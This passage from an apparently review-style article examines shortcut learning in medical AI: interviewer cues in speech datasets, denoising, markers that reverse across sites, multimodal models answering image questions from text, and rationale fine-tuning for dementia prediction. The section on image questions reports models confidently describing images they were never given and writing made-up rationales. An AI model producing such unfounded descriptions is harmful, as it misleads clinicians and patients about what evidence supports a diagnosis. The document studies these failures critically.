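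These experiments also do not show how much a model with access to both speakers relies on the interviewer. One could measure this by swapping the follow-up questions between the transcripts of a depressed and a healthy participant and checking whether the diagnoses change, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped letters between radiographs.

Later work has acknowledged this flaw in DAIC-WOZ but continued to use the dataset. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) describes the prompts as a source of shortcut learning that can inflate performance. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) uses DAIC-WOZ only as a controlled benchmark, after excluding ten interviews with data errors.

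An interviewer's words can also make a disease harder to detect. In *Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression*, Braun, Bayerl and colleagues (2023) trained models to sort German speakers into healthy, mildly impaired and demented groups. One test asked patients to name objects in drawings, and at one hospital the interviewers sometimes gave the more impaired patients the right word. Those words ended up in the transcripts, so a patient who had failed to name an object could look like one who had succeeded. On that hospital's data, a text model's average recall over the three groups was 36%, compared with 33% for guessing.

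### Cleaning the recordings

Many studies already use cleaned versions of the Pitt recordings to reduce the noise. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how denoising affects performance on new patients in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*. They compared the 552 original recordings with a denoised copy and three smaller sets, ADReSS, ADReSSo and ADReSS-M. ADReSS-M contains the same recordings as ADReSSo without the denoising. An automatic quality measure scored the background at 2.73 in the originals and 3.60 in the denoised copy, but its score for the speech itself hardly changed.

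The smaller datasets also differ in their mix of participants. In the original Pitt data, people aged 75 or over account for 38% of the Alzheimer's recordings but only 8% of the healthy ones, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising older voices. ADReSS removes this shortcut by including equal numbers of patients and healthy people in each age group and gender.

The team tested the models externally on the Lu corpus, which has 56 unprocessed recordings of different English speakers doing the Cookie Theft task under different recording conditions. For the main model, they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained speech network. Training on the denoised Pitt recordings gave slightly better results than training on the originals when tested on held-back Pitt recordings, but worse results on the Lu corpus. Training on the original recordings gave the best external result,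 a macro F1 of 0.745.

One explanation is that the denoised training data no longer resembled the noisy test data. To test this, the team trained models on the original Pitt recordings after applying each of five noise-reduction methods, then tested them on the Lu corpus with and without the same treatment. With all five methods, treating both datasets worked better than treating only the training data, but never as well as leaving both untreated. The methods may therefore also have removed or distorted useful parts of the speech.

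This seems to conflict with the finding that the noise in the original recordings predicts the diagnosis. If the models had mainly learned the noise in Pitt, those trained on the original recordings should have transferred worst. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues adjusted the whole speech network, and noise reduction lowered its accuracy on Pitt by 15 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' small classifier performed no worse on Pitt with denoising, which suggests that it relied less on the noise. Its good transfer therefore doesn't show that the noise is harmless to a model that relies on it.

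The external set also has only 56 recordings, so an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The ADReSSo-trained model reached 0.743 when the team cleaned the Lu recordings with one of the five methods, which is practically the same as the best result. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the silence in Pitt works on the silence in the Lu corpus, which would show directly whether the noise cue transfers.

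They also gave the recordings to Kimi-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, without training it on Pitt. Its macro F1 was 0.67 on the original recordings and 0.59 on the denoised copy. It diagnosed dementia more often after denoising, and its F1 for healthy people fell from 0.66 to 0.45. Adding the transcript lowered the macro F1 to 0.65 on the original and 0.48 on the denoised copy. Both versions had the same people saying the same words, so the denoising alone changed the diagnoses.

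### Signs that change direction

Even with clean recordings and a silent interviewer, the signs of dementia might not be the same everywhere. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, using four datasets, none of them the Lu corpus. They sorted the speakers into a healthy group and a risk group, which included people with Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment and other cognitive problems.

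The team measured 70 markers of speech and language, such as speech rate, the share of pronouns and the silence ratio, which is the share of the recording without speech. For each marker in each dataset they calculated a standardised difference:

d = (mean in the risk group − mean in the healthy group) / pooled standard deviation

A positive d means the marker is higher in people at risk. A marker has a direction conflict if its d is positive in at least one dataset and negative in another. Of the 70 markers, 59 had a conflict.

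That number doesn't distinguish markers that really reverse from markers that have no effect, because the definition of a conflict ignores the size of d. A marker unrelated to dementia would have a slightly positive or slightly negative d in each dataset by chance. It would have a 1 in 8 chance of getting the same sign in all four datasets, so about 61 of 70 such markers would show a conflict. The count does show that few markers are consistent. The share of pronouns was one of the exceptions, and was higher in the risk group in all four datasets.

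The silence ratio was higher in the risk group in three datasets and lower in the fourth, the Mandarin collection NCMMSC. Lu and colleagues attribute such changes to differences in tasks and recording procedures, and NCMMSC mixes picture descriptions, fluency tests and free conversation. Suppose that healthy people are silent for 40% of a fluency test and 20% of a conversation, and that patients are silent for 45% and 25%. If fluency tests make up 80% of the healthy recordings but only 20% of the patients' recordings, and the rest are conversations, the average silence is 36% for healthy people and 29% for patients. The patients pause more in both tasks but appear to pause less overall. The study doesn't show whether this happened in NCMMSC, but it is one way a real difference between the groups could appear reversed.

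A model that has learned to associate silence with dementia will then rank people in the wrong order. If the marker is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a model that ranks people by it has an AUC of 0.64 when d is 0.5. If d is −0.5 at the new site, the same model has an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

This is a problem for rationales because long pauses are the kind of evidence that a dementia rationale would cite. The rationale could describe the pauses correctly, and the pauses could really have determined the model's answer. The rationale would then be grounded, faithful and plausible to a clinician, yet the pauses would still push the diagnosis in the wrong direction. Like a chronic cough in a clinic for smokers' lung disease, long pauses aren't strictly a shortcut, but training a model to mention them does not teach it when they apply.

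### Performance on the worst dataset

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a pretrained language model avoids the problem. They converted the transcripts into numerical representations with XLM-R, a multilingual text model, then trained a logistic regression on three datasets at a time and tested it on the held-out fourth. The mean AUC was 0.769, but only 0.520 on NCMMSC.

They compared this with GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever training dataset the model handles worst. After each step, it multiplies each dataset's weight by the exponential of a small constant (here 0.1) times the dataset's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If three datasets started with equal weights and kept losses of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for 100 steps, the first would end up with 87% of the weight. In practice, the extra weight makes the model fit the difficult dataset better, so its loss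 falls. GroupDRO did not help here, with a mean AUC of 0.766 and a worst AUC of 0.504. It is designed to improve results on the worst training dataset, but a new dataset can be difficult for other reasons.

| Held-out dataset | Language | Speakers | AUC, text model | AUC, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin | 116 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Pitt | English | 291 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TAUKADIAL | Mandarin | 169 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
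| Chou | Mandarin | 87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The result for Chou is surprisingly good, given that its patients have only mild impairment and should be harder to detect. An audio model from the same study had AUCs of 0.46 on NCMMSC and 0.50 on Pitt, but 0.84 on TAUKADIAL and 0.96 on Chou. TAUKADIAL and Chou also both have exactly three recordings per speaker. They may share a recording procedure or even some participants. The team's speaker labels include the dataset name, so a person who appears in both would be labeled as two speakers. If the datasets do share a procedure or participants, they are not fully external to each other, and the mean of 0.769 is too high.

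The study's control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. A model trained on randomly shuffled labels had a mean AUC of 0.490, and one that used only metadata such as age and gender had 0.469. Recording and transcript length alone gave 0.580, with a confidence interval from 0.458 to 0.694, so length could still contribute. A model given only the dataset each person came from scored 0.500, but this was inevitable, because everyone in the held-out dataset has the same value. More worryingly, a classifier could identify a recording's dataset from the speech markers with an AUC of 0.899. A model could therefore learn a separate rule for each dataset, as Ong Ly and colleagues suspected of their radiograph network.

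Lu and colleagues' own remedy combines the text model with a few markers. In each round, they selected four of 24 core markers by their average AUC in the three training datasets and trained a second logistic regression on them. On its own, this model had a mean AUC of 0.629 and a worst AUC of 0.588. A model with all 70 markers did much worse, at 0.538 and 0.395. The final score is a weighted average:

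combined score = α × marker score + (1 − α) × text score

The mean AUC rose to 0.785 with α at 0.5, and the worst AUC rose to 0.615 with α at 0.75. Because these results come from different values of α, a clinic would have to choose one before knowing how much its patients resemble the training data.

The improvement on NCMMSC, the worst dataset, is also uncertain. When the team resampled its speakers 2,000 times, the gain of 0.095 over the text model had a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.195, which includes zero. The selection also did not exclude markers that change direction between datasets. It included the silence ratio in all three rounds that had NCMMSC in the training data, although in each round the risk group had a lower ratio in NCMMSC and a higher one in the other two training datasets.

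## Image questions that models answer from the text

The text that accompanies a medical image can reveal the diagnosis, much as an interviewer's questions can reveal that the person being interviewed has depression. Researchers usually test general-purpose models on medical images with multiple-choice questions, each of which has an image, several possible answers, and often a description of the patient. A model that scores well may therefore have found the answers in the text rather than the images.

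### Ways to answer without the image

One question in the Image Challenge, a quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), asks only for the diagnosis and offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave five models this question without the image. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer, and chose it again when the team reordered the options. OpenAI's o3 chose endocarditis both times, and GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image.

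A model can often do better than a lucky guess without using the image, and the description of the patient may be enough. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about a rash under ultraviolet light. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, correctly answered erythrasma from the text alone, because doctors identify that disease with an ultraviolet lamp. A model can also use how common a disease is. GPT-4V diagnosed leprosy in a recent immigrant from Pakistan partly because of the disease's prevalence there. The answer options can help too, if the correct one is longer and more precise than the others. Finally, the model may have seen the published question and its answer during training.

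Only some of these cues are strictly shortcuts. The length of an answer option is one, because it is unrelated to any disease, but a rash that shows up under ultraviolet light is evidence of erythrasma in any clinic.

### More text, higher accuracy

Buckley and colleagues measured how much the text contributed on 945 Image Challenge questions with five options each. GPT-4V Turbo answered 63% correctly with image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. People who took the quiz averaged 49%. The text-only figure probably understates what the text provides, because the team counted refusals as errors and the model often refused when it had a short question and no image.

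The team then sorted the questions into ten groups by text length. The model did as well with the image alone as with both image and text in the group with the shortest texts, and as well with the text alone as with both in the group with the longest. In between, it did best with both, so it was combining them to some extent. Its accuracy rose by a relative 10.2% from each group to the next, which compounds to a factor of 2.4 between the shortest and the longest texts. The increases were similar for Llama-3.2-90B, Gemini Pro 1.0 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5.

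The ten groups contain different cases, so the increase does not show the effect of adding text to a given case. Longer questions might simply be easier. People did no better on them, which counts against that explanation, but people may have needed the extra text to make up for harder images. The comparison within each group is more reliable because the team changed the input and kept the cases the same. On 69 much longer case reports, which a physician graded, adding the images either made no difference or made the diagnoses worse.

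GPT-4V Turbo answered 348 questions correctly from the image alone. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 27% when the added text included a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague, and it chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of cases. A fictional patient description that pointed to a wrong answer reduced accuracy to 6.8%.

The starting figure of 100% is partly due to how the questions were selected. The model's answers varied between runs, so it would probably have missed some of these questions on a second attempt anyway. This variation can't explain why it so often chose the diagnosis in the text. It is harder to say what the model should have done, since a history that fits another disease is normally evidence for that disease, and a doctor might also change their mind. The result is most worrying where the image leaves little doubt. In one example, the model accepted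 the wrong suggestion every time despite an obvious finding in the image.

### Removing the image

Gu and colleagues repeated the removal test on newer models, using 743 questions from NEJM and 1,141 from a similar series in the medical journal JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

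| Model | NEJM | NEJM, no image | JAMA | JAMA, no image | Image essential | Image essential, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

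The small drops on JAMA show that the image was rarely necessary, but not that the models ignored it when they had it. If the text and the image point to the same diagnosis, a model that uses both will lose little when either is missing.

The 175 questions are better evidence of shortcuts. Random guessing would score 20%, and the text contains no clinical clues, yet four of the five models scored between 33% and 38% without the image. Their accuracy above chance must come from the answer options, the frequency of diseases or memorization. GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response to a missing image in a clinic, but it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

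In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models they tested kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end of the range. This ratio exaggerates the role of the text because it doesn't subtract guessing. On a five-option test, a model that scores 60% with the images and guesses at random without them still keeps a third of its accuracy.

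Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Researchers often use that instruction to find questions that don't need the image, so they may have missed some of those questions.

### Changing the answer options

To find out which cues the models used, Gu and colleagues first shuffled the answer options of the 175 questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, o3's from 37.7% to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%, while o4-mini's stayed the same. The team interprets this as reliance on the position of the answer. But GPT-5 lost ten questions without the image and gained eight with it. The team acknowledges that the gain may be random variation, and the loss may be too.

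Next, they replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The rise in accuracy with the image is unsurprising, because a diagnosis from an unrelated question rarely fits the picture. The drop without the image means that GPT-5 must have been using the original options as a set, because a model that recognised a question and had memorised its correct diagnosis should still find that diagnosis among unrelated options. People who write exam questions often choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so GPT-5 may have picked the option that had most in common with the others. Or the five options together may have identified a published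 question that the model had memorised, since a request for the diagnosis alone could belong to hundreds of questions. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" so that models could indicate that the image was missing, but most didn't choose it. Accuracy without the image rose by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but fell by 3 for o3. A model that never chose "Unknown" would be expected to improve by about as much as the three that improved, because it would have one fewer wrong answer to choose from. If GPT-5 had spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, its accuracy would have risen from 37.7% to about 45%, compared with the 42.9% it reached.

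Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested specific features of the wording. In 306 questions where the correct answer was the longest, they lengthened one or two wrong options while trying to preserve the medical content, and left the image and the rest of the text in place. The average accuracy of 17 model configurations dropped by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that the edit attracted them to the lengthened options and did not just make the questions harder.

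Longer options may also have become more plausible, so the team tried shortening the correct answer instead. Models given only the options then chose it 6.8 points less often. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the correct answer was no longer the only option with a phrase such as a location or direction, and by 3.5 points when the team removed conspicuous words like "always" and "only" from the wrong answers.

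Some models depended on length much more than others. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, lost 9.3 points and the small Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

### Reasons for an image that was never there

Asking a model to reason before answering might make it use the image instead of relying on the question's wording. Gu and colleagues tried this on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The sample is small, and some of these models already reason before answering unprompted. Prompting also doesn't change a model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on rationales.

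GPT-5 made up a rationale when the team asked it to explain an answer it had given without the image. The team also reviewed explanations manually and found correct answers with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start, and each further step of reasoning reinforced the mistake.

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models describe images they were not given. They removed the images from questions in 20 categories and counted the answers that described visual details with no sign of doubt. Every model they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average, and most did it 90–100% of the time when given the additional instructions that evaluators commonly use. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It sometimes reported a normal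 result or no diagnosis, but overall it more often reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma.

A rationale for an absent image cannot be grounded, yet nothing in its text reveals this.

The same team's other experiment is directly relevant to rationale training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the model outperformed every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were comparable to the dataset's reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

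A model can therefore use the wording of a question to predict both the answer and a convincing description of the X-ray, so training on rationales only encourages it to use the image if they contain findings that can't be inferred from the question. The held-out questions came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that these textual cues would work on questions from other datasets.

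### Questions selected to need the image

Wang and colleagues tried to build a benchmark without such cues. They began with 7,706 questions from six medical datasets and ran each one with four inputs. The averages below are for 13 configurations of open models. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
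| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

They also trained two models to guess and tested them on 3,743 questions not used in training. One received the options, simple measurements such as their length, and the name of the dataset. It answered 38.1% of questions correctly overall and 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where the correct answer is the single longest option in 38.5% of questions. The other also received the question and answered 53.8% correctly overall. Like the scrambling test for radiographs, this shows which cues are available but doesn't show whether other models use them.

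The team looked for progressively stronger evidence that an individual question contained a shortcut. Rules and GPT-5.4 first flagged suspicious features. The team then tested whether models could answer from part of the input and, where a feature could be safely edited out, whether removing it changed their answers. Medical reviewers examined samples of the edits and judged 142 of 150 changes to the options medically valid.

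The resulting benchmark, MedQA-MM, has 1,000 questions from three of the datasets. Models score 5.2% on it with the question and options, 12.3% with the options only, 28.5% with the image and options, and 26.6% with all three. Random guessing on these datasets would score at least 20%, so the models barely beat chance even with the full input.

These results do not show that nearly all of the original 62.6% came from shortcuts. An accuracy of 5.2% is far below chance, so these questions are not neutral for a model without the image. The team chose them partly for their difficulty and dependence on the image, and may have kept questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Refusals could also lower the score. The team also attributed 29 of 70 sampled errors mainly to faults in the question or its data. The edits to the options avoid the selection problem by comparing each question with a slightly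 changed version of itself, and they lowered accuracy by only 3.5 to 6.6 points.

### Patient history or neglect of the image?

As an example of shortcut learning, Gu and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a productive cough and fever because they often occur with it. A doctor might object that these are symptoms of pneumonia and that ignoring them would be bad medicine. Buckley and colleagues point out that radiologists and pathologists also use written information to improve their diagnoses, but that it can mislead them. They cite a patient whose doctors repeatedly overlooked a spinal cord abnormality on MRI because of an earlier written interpretation.

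The objection is right that the correct diagnosis depends on the symptoms, but it also depends on the image. Suppose a shadow on a radiograph is five times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the probability of pneumonia based on history is 10% for one patient and 50% for another, the shadow raises it to 36% and 83%, multiplying the odds by five in both cases. A model that ignored the image would stay at 10% and 50% whatever the radiograph showed.

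Wang and colleagues likewise argue that one has to judge clinical context question by question, since a patient's age may be necessary evidence in one case and give away the answer in another. A benchmark can fairly test diagnosis with questions that a good doctor could answer from the patient's history, but those questions are a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

Changing the image while keeping the text the same is a better test of whether a model ignores the image than removing the image. Removal cannot settle the question, because a model that uses both properly will also answer from the history when it has nothing else. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that showed a disease from the wrong options, so that a different answer became correct.

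| Model | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, substituted image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The team sees these drops as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers. But most of the models also used the image. A model that ignored it would give the same answers in both conditions, and since no answer is correct in both, its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of cases. The minimum is 29% for o3, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's total is below 100%, which is possible whether or not it used the image. The remaining errors could come from ignoring the image, remembering the original question or, as the team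 acknowledges, substitute images that were harder to read.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit that covers only part of the image, either the region relevant to a finding or an irrelevant one. A model that reads the finding from the image should respond more when the relevant region is covered. In this audit, text-only models were about as accurate as multimodal ones, but only models that used the image matched radiologists. However, Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on ReXVQA, so whether text is enough for expert-level scores seems to depend on the questions.

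A model that responds to the right region may still be using a shortcut. Many images in these benchmarks come from teaching material and have arrows or circles marking the abnormality. Wang and colleagues erased these marks from 200 images and left the medical content in place. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.6 points of accuracy and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.8, while some other models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them. Covering the whole region removes both the mark and the abnormality, so that test alone cannot show which one a model used.

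## Dementia prediction from health records: rationales against labels alone

None of the experiments on radiographs, speech or image questions compared a model fine-tuned on rationales with the same model fine-tuned on labels alone. Su and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale, using health records to predict who would develop dementia within five years. Models that wrote a rationale before the prediction did much worse than models that gave only the prediction. The title of the paper's first version said that training on synthetic rationales "hurts" disease prediction. The October 2026 revision has a milder title, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, which fits the evidence better because the revision also reports a test in which the harm disappeared when the rationale came after the prediction.

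### One patient, three training targets

The records belong to 42,566 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term health study of British volunteers. Of these, 8,802 developed Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. Each record gives the person's sex and a list of events, with their age at each one. The events are first diagnoses of diseases and unusually high or low results on cognitive and lifestyle measures. There are 1,167 possible events, but the average person has 17.7.

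A model could predict dementia from the age at the last event if the records of people with dementia stopped at diagnosis while everyone else's continued. To remove this obvious shortcut, the researchers deleted all events from the year before a dementia diagnosis, matched each case with up to four people of the same sex, and cut off the matched people's records at similar ages.

One man who developed dementia had an alcohol-related disorder at 58, epilepsy at 62, a depressive episode at 69, a high body mass index and low fluid intelligence at 70, cerebrovascular disease and a respiratory infection at 73, and abnormal blood lipids at 74. The label-only target for this record is the digit 1. The "free" rationale is a paragraph before the digit that highlights the alcohol disorder, the epilepsy, the cognitive results and the cerebrovascular disease, and ends with the conclusion that dementia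 within five years is plausible. The "stepwise" rationale contains a list of the relevant events, an assessment of their importance and a conclusion.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, generated both kinds of rationale after being given each person's outcome. It was instructed to use only evidence in the record to explain how the history could lead to dementia or, for people who did not develop it, why the risk appeared lower.

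### Labels alone did better

The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the more reasoning-oriented Qwen3-8B, on 1,533, 3,831 or 15,323 records. Combining these with three kinds of target, four learning rates and seven ways of generating the output gave 504 configurations. All were tested on the same 853 patients, and the reported error counts imply that 189 of these patients developed dementia.

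| | Label only | Free rationale | Stepwise rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.592 |
| Best AUC | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Mean F1 | 0.332 | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Mean recall | 0.256 | 0.237 | 0.228 |

The best AUCs are probably too high because the team picked the best configurations by their results on the test patients. The comparison still holds, since the rationale formats had the same advantage and even their best configurations fell below the median label-only configuration, which had an AUC of 0.755.

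The reported P-values, some below 10⁻⁵⁰, exaggerate the certainty because the 504 results are not independent. They come from only 72 trained models, each used with seven ways of generating output, and all depend on the same 853 people. The size of the gap is more convincing than the P-values.

The gap between models trained on labels alone and those trained on rationales widened with more data. Between the smallest and largest training sets, mean AUC rose by 0.065 for label-only models, by 0.030 for free rationales and by a negligible 0.005 for stepwise rationales. Ross and colleagues saw a similar trend in their language tasks. The reasoning-oriented model, Qwen3-8B, did not help either. Its mean AUC was higher than Qwen2.5's with labels alone (0.750 against 0.719) but lower with free rationales (0.587 against 0.620).

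These results come from a single cohort, with no external test, so rationales might in principle have reduced accuracy here and improved it elsewhere. The experiment also can't show whether writing rationales teaches a network to detect findings in images or sound, because these records already describe the findings in words. The models were also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently to the same training.

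### Were the rationales at fault?

The simplest explanation would be that the rationales were poor, so the team asked a clinical expert to rate a sample of them. The average scores for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of 10. The expert found no invented evidence about patients.

This makes gross errors an unlikely cause, but a rationale can be accurate without helping to distinguish patients who will develop dementia from those who won't. High blood pressure, for example, is a risk factor for dementia, but many people who have it never develop dementia. A stricter check would have been to have GPT-5.4 also write rationales for the wrong outcome, and see whether the expert could distinguish them from the rationales for the correct one.

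In the second check, the team gave the original models five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. Each example was a record with a rationale and a prediction by GPT-5.4. The mean AUC was 0.552 when the models gave only a probability, 0.563 when they reasoned first, and 0.648 when they also had the examples. In Qwen3-8B's output, the share of rationales that mentioned neurological signs or delirium rose from 13% to 80%.

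Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales contain useful information and that the problem lies in training on them. This is plausible, but the test lacks a control that uses the same five patients and their outcomes without the rationales. The examples may have helped just by showing the model what scores to give. In the deterministic setting, Qwen3-8B never gave a probability above 0.35 without the examples, but gave probabilities as high as 0.85 with them.

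### A drift towards general ill health

The best label-only model raised 26 false alarms and missed 98 cases, while the best free-rationale model raised 86 and missed 112. The rationale model classified 77% of the patients correctly, slightly fewer than if it had predicted dementia for nobody.

To see which events mattered, the researchers subtracted the average score of patients without an event from the average score of patients with it. The label-only model's largest differences were for delirium (0.56), Parkinson's disease (0.51) and cerebrovascular disease (0.49), all closely related to dementia. The rationale model also gave higher scores to people with some of these conditions, but its top events included corneal disorders, lung disease and duodenal ulcers. The researchers interpret this as a shift from specific signs of dementia towards general ill health.

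Such differences don't prove that a model used the event itself. People with retinal disorders often have diabetes, so the model may have responded to the diabetes. In addition, some events occurred in only about ten test patients. A direct test would be to delete an event from a record and measure the change in the score, like swapping the letters on a radiograph. The study reports no such edits, so it doesn't establish whether either model relied on a shortcut.

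One misclassified patient, who went on to develop dementia, had high blood pressure, diabetes, depression, anaemia and a very poor result on a timed matching test. The rationale model discounted all of this because the record contained no diagnosis of dementia. But the team had removed the diagnoses that define the outcome from every record, so their absence doesn't help predict risk. A teacher model that has to explain why someone stayed healthy can still mention this absence, and a student model can learn to treat it as a reason to predict no dementia.

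The team repeated the comparison with cardiovascular disease, training Qwen3-8B once on labels and once on free rationales, with 1,533 records each. Labels alone again gave the higher AUC, 0.669 against 0.632, but with 171 cases among the 853 test patients, a difference of this size could be chance. F1 was higher with rationales, 0.181 against 0.056, because the label-only model almost never predicted disease. It found about 5 of the 171 cases, while the rationale model found about 21. A lower threshold would have let the label-only model find more, so the F1 gap is little evidence of which model assessed the patients better. The repeat only weakly supports extending the finding to other diseases.

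### The label-knowledge mismatch

The label-knowledge mismatch is a difference between how a rationale-first model is trained and how it is used. In training, the model learns to give its diagnosis after a rationale whose writer already knew the diagnosis, but for a new patient it has to write the rationale itself without knowing the diagnosis.

In the training data, the man with epilepsy and cerebrovascular disease has a paragraph arguing for dementia, followed by the digit 1. Had he stayed healthy, GPT-5.4 would have received the same record with a 0 and written a paragraph arguing that his risk was lower. In both cases the paragraph determines the digit, so the fine-tuned model learns to rely on it completely. For a new patient, the model has to write the paragraph without a label indicating which side to argue. Its first sentences are in effect a guess, and it then makes its prediction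 as if that guess were established.

This can lower AUC even if the model knows as much about its patients as before. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups:

| Group | Patients | Future cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Medium risk | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| High risk | 200 | 120 | 60% |

A label-only model that scores each patient by their group's risk of dementia has an AUC of 0.83. Suppose a rationale-first model has learned the same risks. For a high-risk patient, it writes a rationale for dementia 60% of the time and against it 40% of the time, then gives a matching score of 1 or 0. Its AUC is only 0.64. If it always wrote a rationale for the more likely outcome, the AUC would be 0.75. Averaging the scores over many rationales for the same patient would bring the AUC back to 0.83, because the model writes a rationale for dementia with a probability equal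 to the patient's risk.

A side result of the study shows that all-or-nothing scores can lower AUC substantially. The label-only models had a mean AUC of about 0.77 when they always chose the most probable token, but 0.615 under one setting of top-p sampling, a method that discards improbable tokens before choosing. The trained models were the same in both cases and wrote no rationale, so the drop can't reflect a difference in what they had learned about the patients. Top-p sampling probably discarded the less probable digit, leaving scores of exactly 0 or 1. Some of the rationale models' deficit may have a similar cause, which the team could check by averaging each patient's score over several rationales.

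A student model can copy its teacher's references to a diagnosis that the student has not been given. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 18,388 case reports, with rationales written by an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher was given the diagnosis and often included a phrase such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy". The student was not given the diagnosis for the 2,000 test cases, but it still named a disease as the ground truth in 33.9% of them. That disease was wrong in 89.1% of those cases, and the student usually repeated the wrong disease as its final diagnosis.

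The student model's accuracy was 2.7% when it named a wrong ground truth and 20.5% when it named none. Part of that difference arose because the first group of patients was harder to diagnose. A second student, trained on the same rationales with the ground-truth phrases deleted, got about 11% of that group right. Across all test cases, deleting the phrases raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

The deletion removes the most obvious sign that the teacher had the answer, but the mismatch remains. In the nemaline myopathy example, the edited rationale still describes the symptoms as classic signs of the disease, which the teacher may have written only because it had the answer. Singh and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on labels alone, so their experiment illustrates the mismatch but does not show whether adding rationales improved on labels alone.

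Teacher models are commonly given the correct label when they generate rationales. *ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues) also uses the correct answers to generate rationales for health records, and researchers working on dementia speech and chest X-rays have shown their teachers the diagnosis.

### Putting the diagnosis first

Reversing the order removes the mismatch. The loss for label-first fine-tuning is

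−log p(y|x) − log p(r|x,y)

The left term is the label-only loss. The right term trains the model to write a rationale for a diagnosis it has already seen, as the teacher did. At inference, the model predicts the diagnosis from the record alone and writes the rationale afterward, so the rationale cannot affect the prediction.

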